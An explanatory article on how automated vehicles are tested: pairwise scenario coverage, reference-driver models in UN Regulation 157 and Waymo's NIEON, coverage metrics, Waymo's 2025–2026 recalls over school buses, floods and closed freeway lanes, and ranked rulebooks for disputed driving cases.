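Each run sets all ten factors and therefore covers 45 pairs of values at once, so covering all 720 pairs takes at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 runs. The actual number has to be somewhat higher because some pairs repeat, but a few dozen runs are enough. A team can run that many for every hazard on a long list.

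Pairwise testing will expose any failure that takes only two particular values, such as heavy rain and a black car, but it may miss one that needs three at once. There are 7,680 three-way combinations of values (120 groups of three factors, with 64 combinations each), and a suite of 30 runs can include at most 3,600 of them, fewer than half.

In Waymo's scooter test, for example, a vehicle might cope with any two of three conditions (a rider leaving the crosswalk, a truck blocking the view, and low sun) yet hit the rider when all three coincide. A team can instead require every three-way combination, which takes at least 64 runs and in practice more, or require them only for the factors it considers most dangerous together.

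Waymo also avoids sampling all the combinations, by dividing the possible scenarios into segments and choosing representative ones from each, as ISO 34502 suggests. Kusano and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. The automated vehicle should be in the lane nearest the driveway, and parked cars that block the view may matter a great deal. Whether the road has two or five lanes in that direction probably makes no difference, so the engineers need not vary the number of lanes.

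This saves more runs than pairwise testing when the engineers are right about what matters, but if they are wrong, they have left out the tests that would have revealed their mistake. Pairwise testing is more mechanical and guards better against that kind of mistake, although engineers still have to choose the factors and values. Software that searches for failures automatically can explore some combinations that both methods leave out.

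### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

Some foreseeable cases have a simple pass criterion. A vehicle passes the school-bus test if it stops and stays stopped. For a cut-in, "no collision" is too strict, because a car can cut in so closely that no driver could avoid hitting it. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call failing a vehicle on a test it could not physically have passed a false rejection. They find that many methods for generating critical tests produce such tests.

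ISO 34502 offers two ways to set the objective. One is a maximum rate, such as less than one hazardous action in a given number of hours, which limits the total risk. The other is a reference driver, a model of a competent and attentive human whose performance the system has to match. Testers can use this model to judge the system's performance in each event.

UN Regulation No. 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on a highway. Under the regulation, a crash is preventable if a simulated competent and careful driver would have avoided it. The regulation describes this reference driver in enough detail to use in calculations.

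In the regulation's simpler model, the driver brakes but never steers. The driver notices a cut-in once the other car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. A cut-in counts as dangerous if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

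In one example, an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in at a steady 30 km/h, so the gap between them closes at 8.33 metres per second. The other car is moving sideways fast enough to end up in the automated car's path. The reference driver uses up the gap as follows, starting when the other car crosses the 0.375-metre threshold.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
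| Recognising the risk | 0.40 s | 3.3 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.80 s | 2.4 m |
| **Total** | **2.55 s** | **16.5 m** |

For any closing speed $v$ high enough to require full braking, with $a$ as the full deceleration, the necessary gap is:

$$d = 1.15v + \left(0.6v - \frac{0.6^2 a}{6}\right) + \frac{(v - 0.3a)^2}{2a}$$

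If the gap is 20 metres when the other car crosses the threshold, the reference driver slows to that car's speed with 3.5 metres left between them. The crash counts as preventable, and an automated system that hits the car fails. If the gap is 15 metres, the reference driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 17 km/h. That crash counts as unpreventable, so it is not held against the system. The regulation allows slightly harder braking once the cars fully overlap, but this moves the boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes by less than half a metre.

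The regulation also contains a more cautious model, and a manufacturer can take guidance from either. This model tracks where the other car is heading, reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 6 metres per second squared. Even if it detects the cut-in no sooner than the simpler model, it needs a gap of only about 14 metres to avoid a crash in the same example. A crash at a 15-metre gap is therefore preventable under this model but not under the simpler one.

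### How realistic the reference drivers are

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the driver had braked in time. They reconstructed the movements from video, removed the driver's braking and let each model take over. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

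The simpler model braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median delay of half a second across the 34. It crashed in three events that the real drivers had survived. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, and the model's threshold and reaction time stayed the same however urgent the situation was. The cautious model never crashed, but it braked before the real driver in 28 of the 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

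The sample is small and covers only one type of conflict. It also leaves out drivers who steered or were distracted, and almost every event in the database was a near-crash, which means the drivers had avoided a collision. However, the drivers were not chosen for their skill, and two-thirds were under 35, so a model of a "competent and careful" driver should not be slower than they were.

If the reference driver reacts too slowly, a system can pass despite crashes that a good human driver would have avoided. Olleja and colleagues point out that the pass criterion becomes unnecessarily strict when the reference driver brakes at every slight drift, because it may then avoid a crash that no human could have.

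It also matters whether the reference is a careful driver or a typical one. D-RISK showed people pairs of simulated responses to three road situations. In each pair, one response was reconstructed from a real driver's behaviour on a UK traffic camera and the other came from an automated system, but viewers did not know which was which. On a scale from 0 (dangerous) to 10 (safe), the human responses averaged between 2.2 and 3.2 per situation. The automated ones averaged higher, but only between 4.8 and 5.7, around the middle of the scale.

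The global rules of June 2026 still compare an ADS with a human driver but do not prescribe one model of that driver. UN News reports that an ADS must match or exceed a competent human driver. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this standard, with no single approach presumed better. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules also rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service than on strict tests. Leaving the choice of model open avoids writing one faulty model into law for every kind of vehicle, but each regulator must then judge whether a company's chosen reference is demanding enough.

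### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger when it begins. No real driver meets this standard, because everyone looks away at times. In simulations of real fatal crashes, NIEON replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

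The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Kusano and colleagues explain that NIEON's response time comes from data on human drivers and gets shorter when a danger develops faster. In this respect, NIEON avoids the fault that Olleja and colleagues later found in the UN's simpler model. Waymo also simulates NIEON braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and counts whichever ends best, whereas a human would have to pick one without knowing the outcome.

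Waymo sorts its scenarios into safety groups by type of conflict and type of road user. In each group, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, its system must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. A serious injury event is a collision where the predicted probability of a serious injury exceeds 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those scenarios harder for its own system to pass.

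Scenarios are useful for this comparison only if a better driver would do better in them. Waymo checks this by varying NIEON's response time. If a slower NIEON crashes about as often as a faster one, the scenarios in that group are too easy, impossible or too few, and the engineers add more scenarios.

Waymo does the scoring in simulation, mostly with sensor data recorded on a test track. Before each launch of a driverless service, it repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a real track with the same software, using soft dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, so that its errors are on the cautious side. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with unchanged software, and the collision score for a group usually varied by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios.

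This is a much stronger test than counting collisions without a reference. It prevents a good score with cars from hiding a bad one with cyclists, and it identifies crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided. But a vehicle can still pass a group despite crashing in a scenario where NIEON avoids a crash, if it does well enough in the group's other scenarios. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to require the vehicle to outperform NIEON in every variation.

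The tests also leave out crashes with third parties. If the vehicle brakes hard for a pedestrian and stops in front of a van that was not part of the original conflict, the evaluation does not count the van's collision with it. Waymo itself wrote the scenarios, designed the reference driver and set its response time, so an outside reviewer would need to see all three to judge how meaningful a pass is.

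### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have reached. The set may be the hazards on a list, the road types in the ODD, or the 720 pairs of values in the cut-in example. A coverage figure means little unless the team states which set it used.

A team with at least one test for 330 of Czarnecki's 347 hazards has covered 95% of the list. That figure does not show how serious the other 17 are, and it cannot account for hazards missing from the list. After the initial top-down pass, the list had about a hundred entries. A team could have tested them all and reported 100% coverage, but those tests would cover less than a third of the present list.

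Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most did not satisfy two assumptions engineers usually make. The first is that a vehicle which passes a hard test will pass easier versions of it. The second is that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would complete it from any point along the way. A car may therefore avoid a collision when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, but hit it when the gap is 25 metres. Testing four values of each factor on such a system provides little assurance about the values in between.

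Coverage measures which scenarios the team ran, and the pass rate measures how many of them the vehicle passed. A company that reports only a figure such as "95% of scenarios passed" leaves out several things readers need to know.

An overall pass rate does not show where the failures are. Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios, 900 with other vehicles and 100 with pedestrians. If the vehicle fails 50 scenarios, all with pedestrians, it has passed 95% overall but only half of the pedestrian tests.

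The figure also depends on how hard the tests are. Adding 1,000 scenarios that any system would pass raises the score from 95% to 97.5% without any change to the vehicle. Some passes may also be worthless. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without adjusting anything. A careful system and a reckless one would both pass, which they call a false acceptance. Some of the 5% of failures may also be crashes that nobody could have prevented.

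A pass rate also does not measure risk on the road, because it counts a failed scenario the same whether it comes up every day or once in the life of a fleet. Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues state that the aim is not to estimate a crash rate.

A pass rate can also rise because the developers have tuned the software to the test. If they keep adjusting it until it passes the same 1,000 scenarios, it may handle those scenarios but few others. Keeping some concrete scenarios secret from the developers helps detect this, as long as the secret ones are not near copies of the rest.

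A team can check the list itself against new events. When Waymo's test vehicles meet a conflict on the road, engineers look for a match in the scenario database and add the conflict if they find none. The share of new conflicts that already had a match would be a better measure of the list than the pass rate. If 98 of the latest 100 had a match, the list probably covers most of the common conflicts in the city where the vehicles drive, but 100 conflicts are too few to reveal much about the rarest ones.

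## Why robotaxis still failed foreseeable cases

Listing a case and writing a test for it do not guarantee that a vehicle will handle it. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. All three cases are foreseeable, and a driver should stay stopped for the bus, keep out of deep water and stay out of lanes that a road crew has closed.

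In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so its recalls consist of new software or new limits on where the cars drive. Waymo writes the filings itself, and they give dates, causes and fixes, but little about the tests it had run beforehand.

### School buses and the rule about priority vehicles

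Waymo's software has a rule against blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The rule is sensible, but in 2025 it conflicted with the duty to stay stopped for a school bus.

Waymo explained the conflict in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Earlier releases had the same rule about clearing the path but did not produce this behaviour.

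The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo found it by monitoring the fleet. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video showed a Waymo passing a bus that was unloading children. NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

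In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in how often its vehicles passed stopped school buses and identified the cause. The company decided on 30 October to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule, and installed it on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

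### Regression testing

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. To catch regressions, engineers keep a fixed set of tests, rerun it on every new release and compare the results with those of the previous release. They investigate each test that used to pass and now fails, even if the overall pass rate has gone up.

A regression test for the August fault would need a school bus with its stop arm out and a car that has to wait for it. The test would have to run until the bus retracts the arm. If it ended when the car stopped, a car that would have driven on with the arm still out would pass the test.

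Counting collisions, as Waymo's collision-avoidance tests do, would not be enough either, because a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone if no child is crossing. The test has to pass or fail the car on whether it obeys the traffic rule.

Because the fault arose from predictions about other vehicles, the tests should also vary how long the bus waits, whether it creeps forward and whether another bus is queuing behind the robotaxi.

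The fault occurred only "in certain circumstances", so a single run could easily miss it. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of encounters, the probability that $n$ independent runs will reveal it at least once is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A few dozen test runs may cover every pair of scenario values and still miss an intermittent fault. If the car drives on too early in 2% of encounters, thirty runs would have only a 45% chance of revealing the fault, and it would take about 150 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

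After a software change, rerunning every test is safer than rerunning only those that seem relevant. Engineers who alter the prediction software might repeat the tests with cut-ins and crossing pedestrians but skip the one with a stationary bus, even though any rule that uses the predictions could now behave differently.

Engineers could have found the conflict before August by reviewing the rules in pairs. A system with 30 driving rules has 435 pairs. For each pair, engineers can check whether the two rules would require opposite actions in any scene. If so, they can decide which rule should prevail and write a test for the conflict. Most pairs never conflict, and hindsight makes this one look more obvious than it was, but both rules concern how to behave around a school bus, so reviewers should have examined them together.

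### School-bus passings after the fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the updates had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had documented 19 illegal passings and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. According to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*, at least five of the passings came after the update, and the district said Waymo had refused its request. The district had counted 23 passings by January 2026, when Education Week (2026) reported that the violations had continued after the recall.

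At least one of the later passings had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

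Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed the agent's mistake. A company can test its remote staff by sending them recorded scenes with known answers and measuring how often the staff get them wrong. It can also deliberately give the car a wrong answer in simulation to see whether the car drives on while its sensors still show flashing red lights. In this case, ignoring the agent would have meant only a short wait.

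In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

This is good evidence that the school-bus problem continued after the update, but it does not show that the update failed to correct the original fault. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas the later incidents could have built up over a much longer period, so the rate per encounter may have fallen even though most incidents came later. The public cannot calculate that rate because the total number of incidents is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came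 After the Software Fix* (2026).

Bot Mutiny also reports Waymo's reply that the company has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the cars have stopped passing school buses, because the first known event in September 2025 did not lead to a citation.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that it might not be able to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems for the defect, which it described as affecting higher-speed roads.

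Koopman warned that a system may fail to interpret a flooded road, but here the system recognised the hazard and still responded wrongly. The software would have passed a perception test, in which engineers show it labelled images and count how many objects it detects. The team needed a test that continued until the car stopped or entered the water.

It also needed to run that test at several speeds. A car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 53 metres from 40 mph, ignoring reaction time. At 40 mph, the system has to identify the water from four times as far away, so a car that passes the test on a slow street could fail it on a faster one.

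The filing does not explain why the car slowed instead of stopping. The software may have confirmed too late that there was water ahead, or it may have rated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the test with and without traffic behind the car, and with the water visible from different distances.

Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing the ODD. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was an interim remedy, and Waymo said it was still developing the final one. NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

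Narrowing the ODD is a good emergency measure because a company can do it within hours, without changing the driving software in ways that might cause a regression. However, the cars still cannot respond properly to a flood on a road the restrictions left open. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, when a restriction triggered by rain would not apply.

The company can test the restrictions by applying them to records of past storms and floods. It should count how many flooded roads would have stayed open to the cars, and how many hours of service it would have cancelled unnecessarily.

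### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had several rounds of problems with roadworks in 2026. The table's spring dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on 2 July, and its autumn dates from press accounts of a later filing, 26E086, in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

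| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software from 16 June |
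| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Stopped freeway trips in all its markets |

The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Waymo said the Bay Area entries happened because the system failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault because the software wrongly ranked two sound rules, avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes.

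A test for that conflict would place a hazard, such as a slow truck or debris, in the car's lane beside a coned-off lane that looks empty. The car should brake or change to an open lane, and it fails if it crosses the line of cones. A test with only the cones might not expose the fault, because the car would have no reason to leave its lane.

Waymo's June update made its cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. The company also changed how it identified planned roadworks and expanded what remote staff could do if a car entered a closure. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

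The November recall shows that these changes were not enough. Wilkins reports that the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", yet three cars entered closed lanes three days later. Rivers puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and reports that Waymo had no final remedy yet. Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, along with a separate one over police hand signals.

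The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that the November recalls covered 3,871 vehicles, but that is the number in the June filing and was probably carried over from it. The November count is higher, but it covers the whole fleet, including sixth-generation systems, which the June recall did not include, so it does not mean that more cars had failed.

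The date of the three entries on US Route 101 near Burlingame is also uncertain. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week, which fits the three entries on 9 November in the recall filing.

### California's freeway restriction

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones. The DMV told KQED that the latest incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions imposed after the events of May. The order will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix.

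Another incident contributed to the decision. Highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo tried to overtake them. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

The order applies only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in California in 2026.

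### Testing whether a fix generalises

A fix can work on the incidents that prompted it and fail on others of the same type. The 13 incidents in the June filing happened on only three dates. Cars that enter the same closure on the same night record much the same scene, so the 13 incidents may have given the engineers only a few layouts to learn from.

Keeping some closures secret from the developers helps show whether a fix generalises. The team should choose the secret closures by city, road crew and date, because picking recordings at random would leave the developers with near copies of them. The team would then have had to test a fix for the Phoenix incidents on Bay Area closures before the cars returned to freeways there.

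The team can also vary the clues that a lane is closed. Road crews usually combine several, such as a ramp sign, cones, barrels, an illuminated arrow or a parked truck. In simulation, engineers can remove one clue at a time, knock over some cones or widen the gaps between them. If the car stays out of the lane only when every clue is present, it has learned a particular layout and will probably fail at a real site with a missing sign.

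Lane-closure tests also need matching scenes in which the lane is open. Otherwise, a car could pass the tests by treating every cone as a closure, then stop in fast traffic for a cone that fell off a truck. Flood tests likewise need scenes with wet but passable roads, because a car that refuses to cross any wet patch would also avoid deep water.

For planned closures, the company can also run a simpler check by comparing the road authority's list with its cars' map each night and correcting any differences before the cars set off. This would catch missing entries like the planned works in Phoenix, but the cars would still need to recognise emergency closures and roadworks that start early.

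### Waymo's replies and its crash comparison

In a statement to Gizmodo quoted by Wilkins, Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company said its data showed that it was making roads safer by reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. It also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

A large reduction in serious crashes would matter more to public safety than a small number of illegal school-bus passings. But the crash rate cannot show whether the cars handle school buses or roadworks correctly. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or the autumn freeway incidents, so those events would not affect the crash rate. Whether a car in a closed lane hits someone depends partly on where the workers are standing.

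For school buses, a more relevant comparison would be how many times per thousand encounters robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets illegally pass a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the December 2025 recall, but the filing gives no rate for either group.

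## Testing cases in which the right action is disputed

Engineers can simulate a judgement-defying case, such as the truck that blocks a narrow one-way street. They can vary the width of the street and the length of the delay, and record exactly how the car responds. But careful drivers disagree about what to do there, so the engineers cannot write a pass criterion that everyone would accept.

Software engineers call the source of the right answer in a test its "oracle". When another vehicle cuts in, a reference driver can serve as the oracle. A judgement-defying case has no oracle, so running more scenarios only produces more results that nobody can mark. A team under pressure to report a number may fall back on an easy measure such as "no collision". A car can meet that criterion by sitting behind a parked truck until its battery runs down, or by crossing a solid line on a blind bend when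 nothing happens to be coming.

### Why people disagree about the right action

Some disputes arise because the car cannot obey two rules at once. If a delivery van stops beside a solid line, for instance, the car must either cross the line or stay stuck. Lawmakers can settle such conflicts by writing exceptions, as in Britain's Highway Code, which lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Where the law has no such exception, a careful driver might still cross, and the test team has to choose whether to judge the car by the law as written or by ordinary good driving.

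*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of driving tests with ranked rules, describes two real conflicts of this kind. A Waymo swerved out of its lane, almost into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Hardly anyone would object to the Waymo's swerve, but the Tesla's manoeuvre is more debatable because it was mainly for the passengers' comfort.

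Other disputes concern authority or intent. For example, someone standing in the road may wave the car through a red light. The person may be a plain-clothes officer, a passer-by helping after a crash or a prankster, and may be waving to a different car. People may agree on what the car should do if the person is an officer and what it should do if not, but they disagree about how strong the evidence must be before the car acts. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, adds the case of a police detour that leads onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive.

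In a third kind of case, every option may hurt someone, as when a child runs onto a busy highway.

The remedy depends on the kind of dispute. If two rules conflict, a regulator can rank them. If it is unclear who is waving, better perception or a call to remote assistance can reduce the doubt. Waymo says its cars sometimes make such calls before crossing an intersection whose signals have lost power. If every available action would cause harm, none of these remedies can provide a harmless one.

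### The recall over police hand signals

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars behave at intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already finished updating the software on 6 November.

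Much of this case is foreseeable, because drivers in the United States must obey an officer who is directing traffic, even against a green light. An order to stop still applies when a van passes between the car and the officer. Engineers can therefore write an ordinary test in which an officer stops the car, a van blocks the view for a few seconds, and the car fails if it moves before the officer releases it.

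The law does not specify how a car should recognise who is directing traffic, or when an order has ended. If an officer who has stopped the car disappears behind a bus for two seconds, the car should stay where it is. If the officer drives away in a patrol car, the stopped car should go. Careful drivers would disagree about whether to go if the officer had been out of sight for a minute and other cars had started to move.

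A team can test this by running the same scene with the officer hidden for two seconds, ten seconds, a minute and five minutes. It can set firm pass criteria for the shortest times and for the scene in which the officer visibly leaves, and treat only the runs in between as disputed. It can also vary the person, from a uniformed officer to a road worker to a passer-by in ordinary clothes.

In May, Waymo reported a crash at another police-controlled intersection to NHTSA (2026), though nothing in the report links it to the recall. A robotaxi in Austin stopped where officers were directing traffic, then entered the intersection once the cross traffic had cleared. It collided with a car that an officer had directed to enter from the side. No one reported an injury. The report mentions no signal from an officer to the Waymo. An empty intersection is a good reason to go at a stop sign, but not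 where an officer is directing traffic.

Slowing for an officer also carries a risk. According to another Waymo report to NHTSA (2026), a robotaxi approaching a green light in Los Angeles in January began to slow for a uniformed officer directing traffic from the edge of the road, and was in a collision with an SUV. A test suite that only penalised cars for ignoring officers would reward a car that braked for everyone in uniform near a kerb. The suite also needs scenes in which the officer is controlling a different stream of traffic and the car should carry on.

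### Ranking the rules in advance

Testers can create a pass criterion for a rule conflict by deciding beforehand which rule gives way. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy did this with a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, though the ranking may be incomplete.

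Each rule $r$ is a function that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Zero means the car complied fully, and higher numbers mean worse violations. A rule on a 45 km/h speed limit might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h. If the car has to exceed the limit for a more important reason, it will do so as briefly as possible.

To compare two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, the rulebook applies this test:

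$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$ does, $x$ does better on a more important rule.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how the order determines the result. A truck has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid line. The car has three possible paths, and a 1 marks the rule each path breaks.

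| Path | Do not get stuck | Do not cross the line | Keep clear of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each path breaks one rule, so the best path is the one that breaks the least important rule. If "do not get stuck" ranks lowest, the car waits. If the rule against crossing the line ranks lowest, the car crosses the line. If the clearance rule ranks lowest, the car squeezes past the truck.

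Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the planning software of their research car, a Renault Zoe, with avoiding a blockage as the top priority. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave a stopped vehicle more room. When they reversed the two rules, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

A team can use a rulebook without agreeing on a complete order for its rules. Suppose everyone agrees that getting stuck is the worst violation here, but they disagree about whether the line or the clearance matters more. The test above then ranks waiting below both other paths and leaves those two unranked, so the team can fail a car that waits and pass one that takes either of the other paths.

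The team can also list every complete order of the rules that the parties to the dispute would accept, and fail a path only if none of these orders ranks it first. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* deliberately leaves the order of some rules unspecified, and *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes earlier work that enumerated all the complete orders compatible with a partial one.

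Chang and colleagues use a ranking of rules to measure how serious a failure is. Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules below it, and a test run's "error value" is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. If keeping enough clearance ranks first, not crossing the line second and not getting stuck third, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. A car that crosses the line and still gets stuck scores 3, which is better than the 4 for a car that squeezes past with too little clearance. In a complete ranking, breaking one rule always adds more to the error value than breaking all the rules below it.

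### Where fixed rankings fail

The right order of priority among rules can depend on the circumstances. Most people would wait ten seconds for a truck driver to finish unloading, but few would wait three hours before crossing the line to pass. If "do not cross the line" outranks "do not get stuck", no delay is long enough to justify crossing. Engineers can fix this by adding a higher-priority rule against being stuck for over two minutes, but then they have to defend the choice of two minutes.

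Weighted scores allow trade-offs instead. The engineers multiply each violation by a number and add up the results. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats this as the case in which all the rules have equal rank. A long enough delay then outweighs a brief crossing of the line, but it can also outweigh a near miss with a cyclist. Strict priority is safer for the rules that protect people, and weights suit the rules about comfort and progress.

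How a team measures violations also matters. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and found that two reasonable versions of the same rule could favour different paths. Suppose one path passes four parked cars and is 0.2 metres too close to each, while another is 0.5 metres too close to one car and leaves enough room for the other three. The first path is better if the rule counts only the largest violation (0.2 metres against 0.5), but the second is better if the rule adds the violations up (0.5 metres against 0.8). Two companies could therefore publish the same ranking of rules and still pass different behaviour.

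Chang and colleagues also checked their rankings against people's preferences between pairs of recorded paths. The ranking differed from their preferences in about 20% of the pairs, but people also differed from one another, and the median annotator matched the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time. Rankings written for a particular kind of scenario did better than one fixed ranking, so context explains some of the mismatch. But a company with many rankings can more easily find one to justify whatever its car did, so it should record which ranking applies to which scenarios before it runs the tests.

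Rankings are most contentious when every option causes harm. In another experiment by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the software's model of the scene, about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not stop in time.

With one rule covering all collisions, the software swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by someone else. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

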